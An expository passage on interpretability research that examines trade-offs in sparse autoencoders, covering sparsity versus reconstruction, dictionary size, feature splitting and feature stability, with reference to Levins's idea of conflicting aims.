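The best candidate for a conflict of Levins's kind is between accuracy and sparsity in sparse autoencoders. For one feature of strength x, the autoencoder chooses a coefficient f to minimize

(x − f)² + λf

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The minimum is at f = x − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder reads a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and ignores any feature weaker than 0.1, even if it has found exactly the right direction.

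Part of this conflict came from the sparsity penalty, which newer TopK autoencoders don't need because they keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. A stricter conflict between sparsity and reconstruction remains, because for a given dictionary, allowing more active features can never make the best possible reconstruction worse. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of variance explained from 86% to 90%.

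A larger dictionary eases that conflict too, but only some of its additional features capture new information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features. Increasing the size from 12,288 to 98,304 features lowered the error from 1.46 to 1.14, while the average number of active features stayed at about 44. When they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", added information that the smaller ones had missed. Others were finer versions of existing features, or combinations of several.

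Combined features, like the earlier "green circle", let a dictionary use fewer entries per input, but they make the dictionary larger. With ten colors, ten shapes and ten sizes, a dictionary can have 30 entries and use three per input, or have 1,000 entries and use one. No improvement in training can minimize both the dictionary's size and the number of entries used per input.

The aims conflict, but the dictionaries need not contradict each other, since "blue square" translates exactly into "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tried such translations by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others, but overall it explained only 55% of the variance in the first autoencoder's feature directions. Splitting may also depend on the method, since parameter decomposition produced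 about the same number of parts no matter how many the researchers allowed.

Other trade-offs have already proved temporary. With about 60 features active, an older type of autoencoder had 81% stable features and explained 83% of the variance, compared with 52% and 89% for TopK. It seemed that researchers had to choose between reproducible features and accurate ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It was more stable than an ordinary TopK dictionary and almost as accurate, so the earlier methods had not reached the boundary, in Levins's terms.

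Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. Someone who has to inspect every entry would want a small dictionary, and someone explaining a single answer would want few active entries. If no single dictionary could serve both well, even with a good translation, they would have Levins's reason for keeping two. Leask and colleagues don't identify which size suits which task, so this case for keeping two is plausible but untested.
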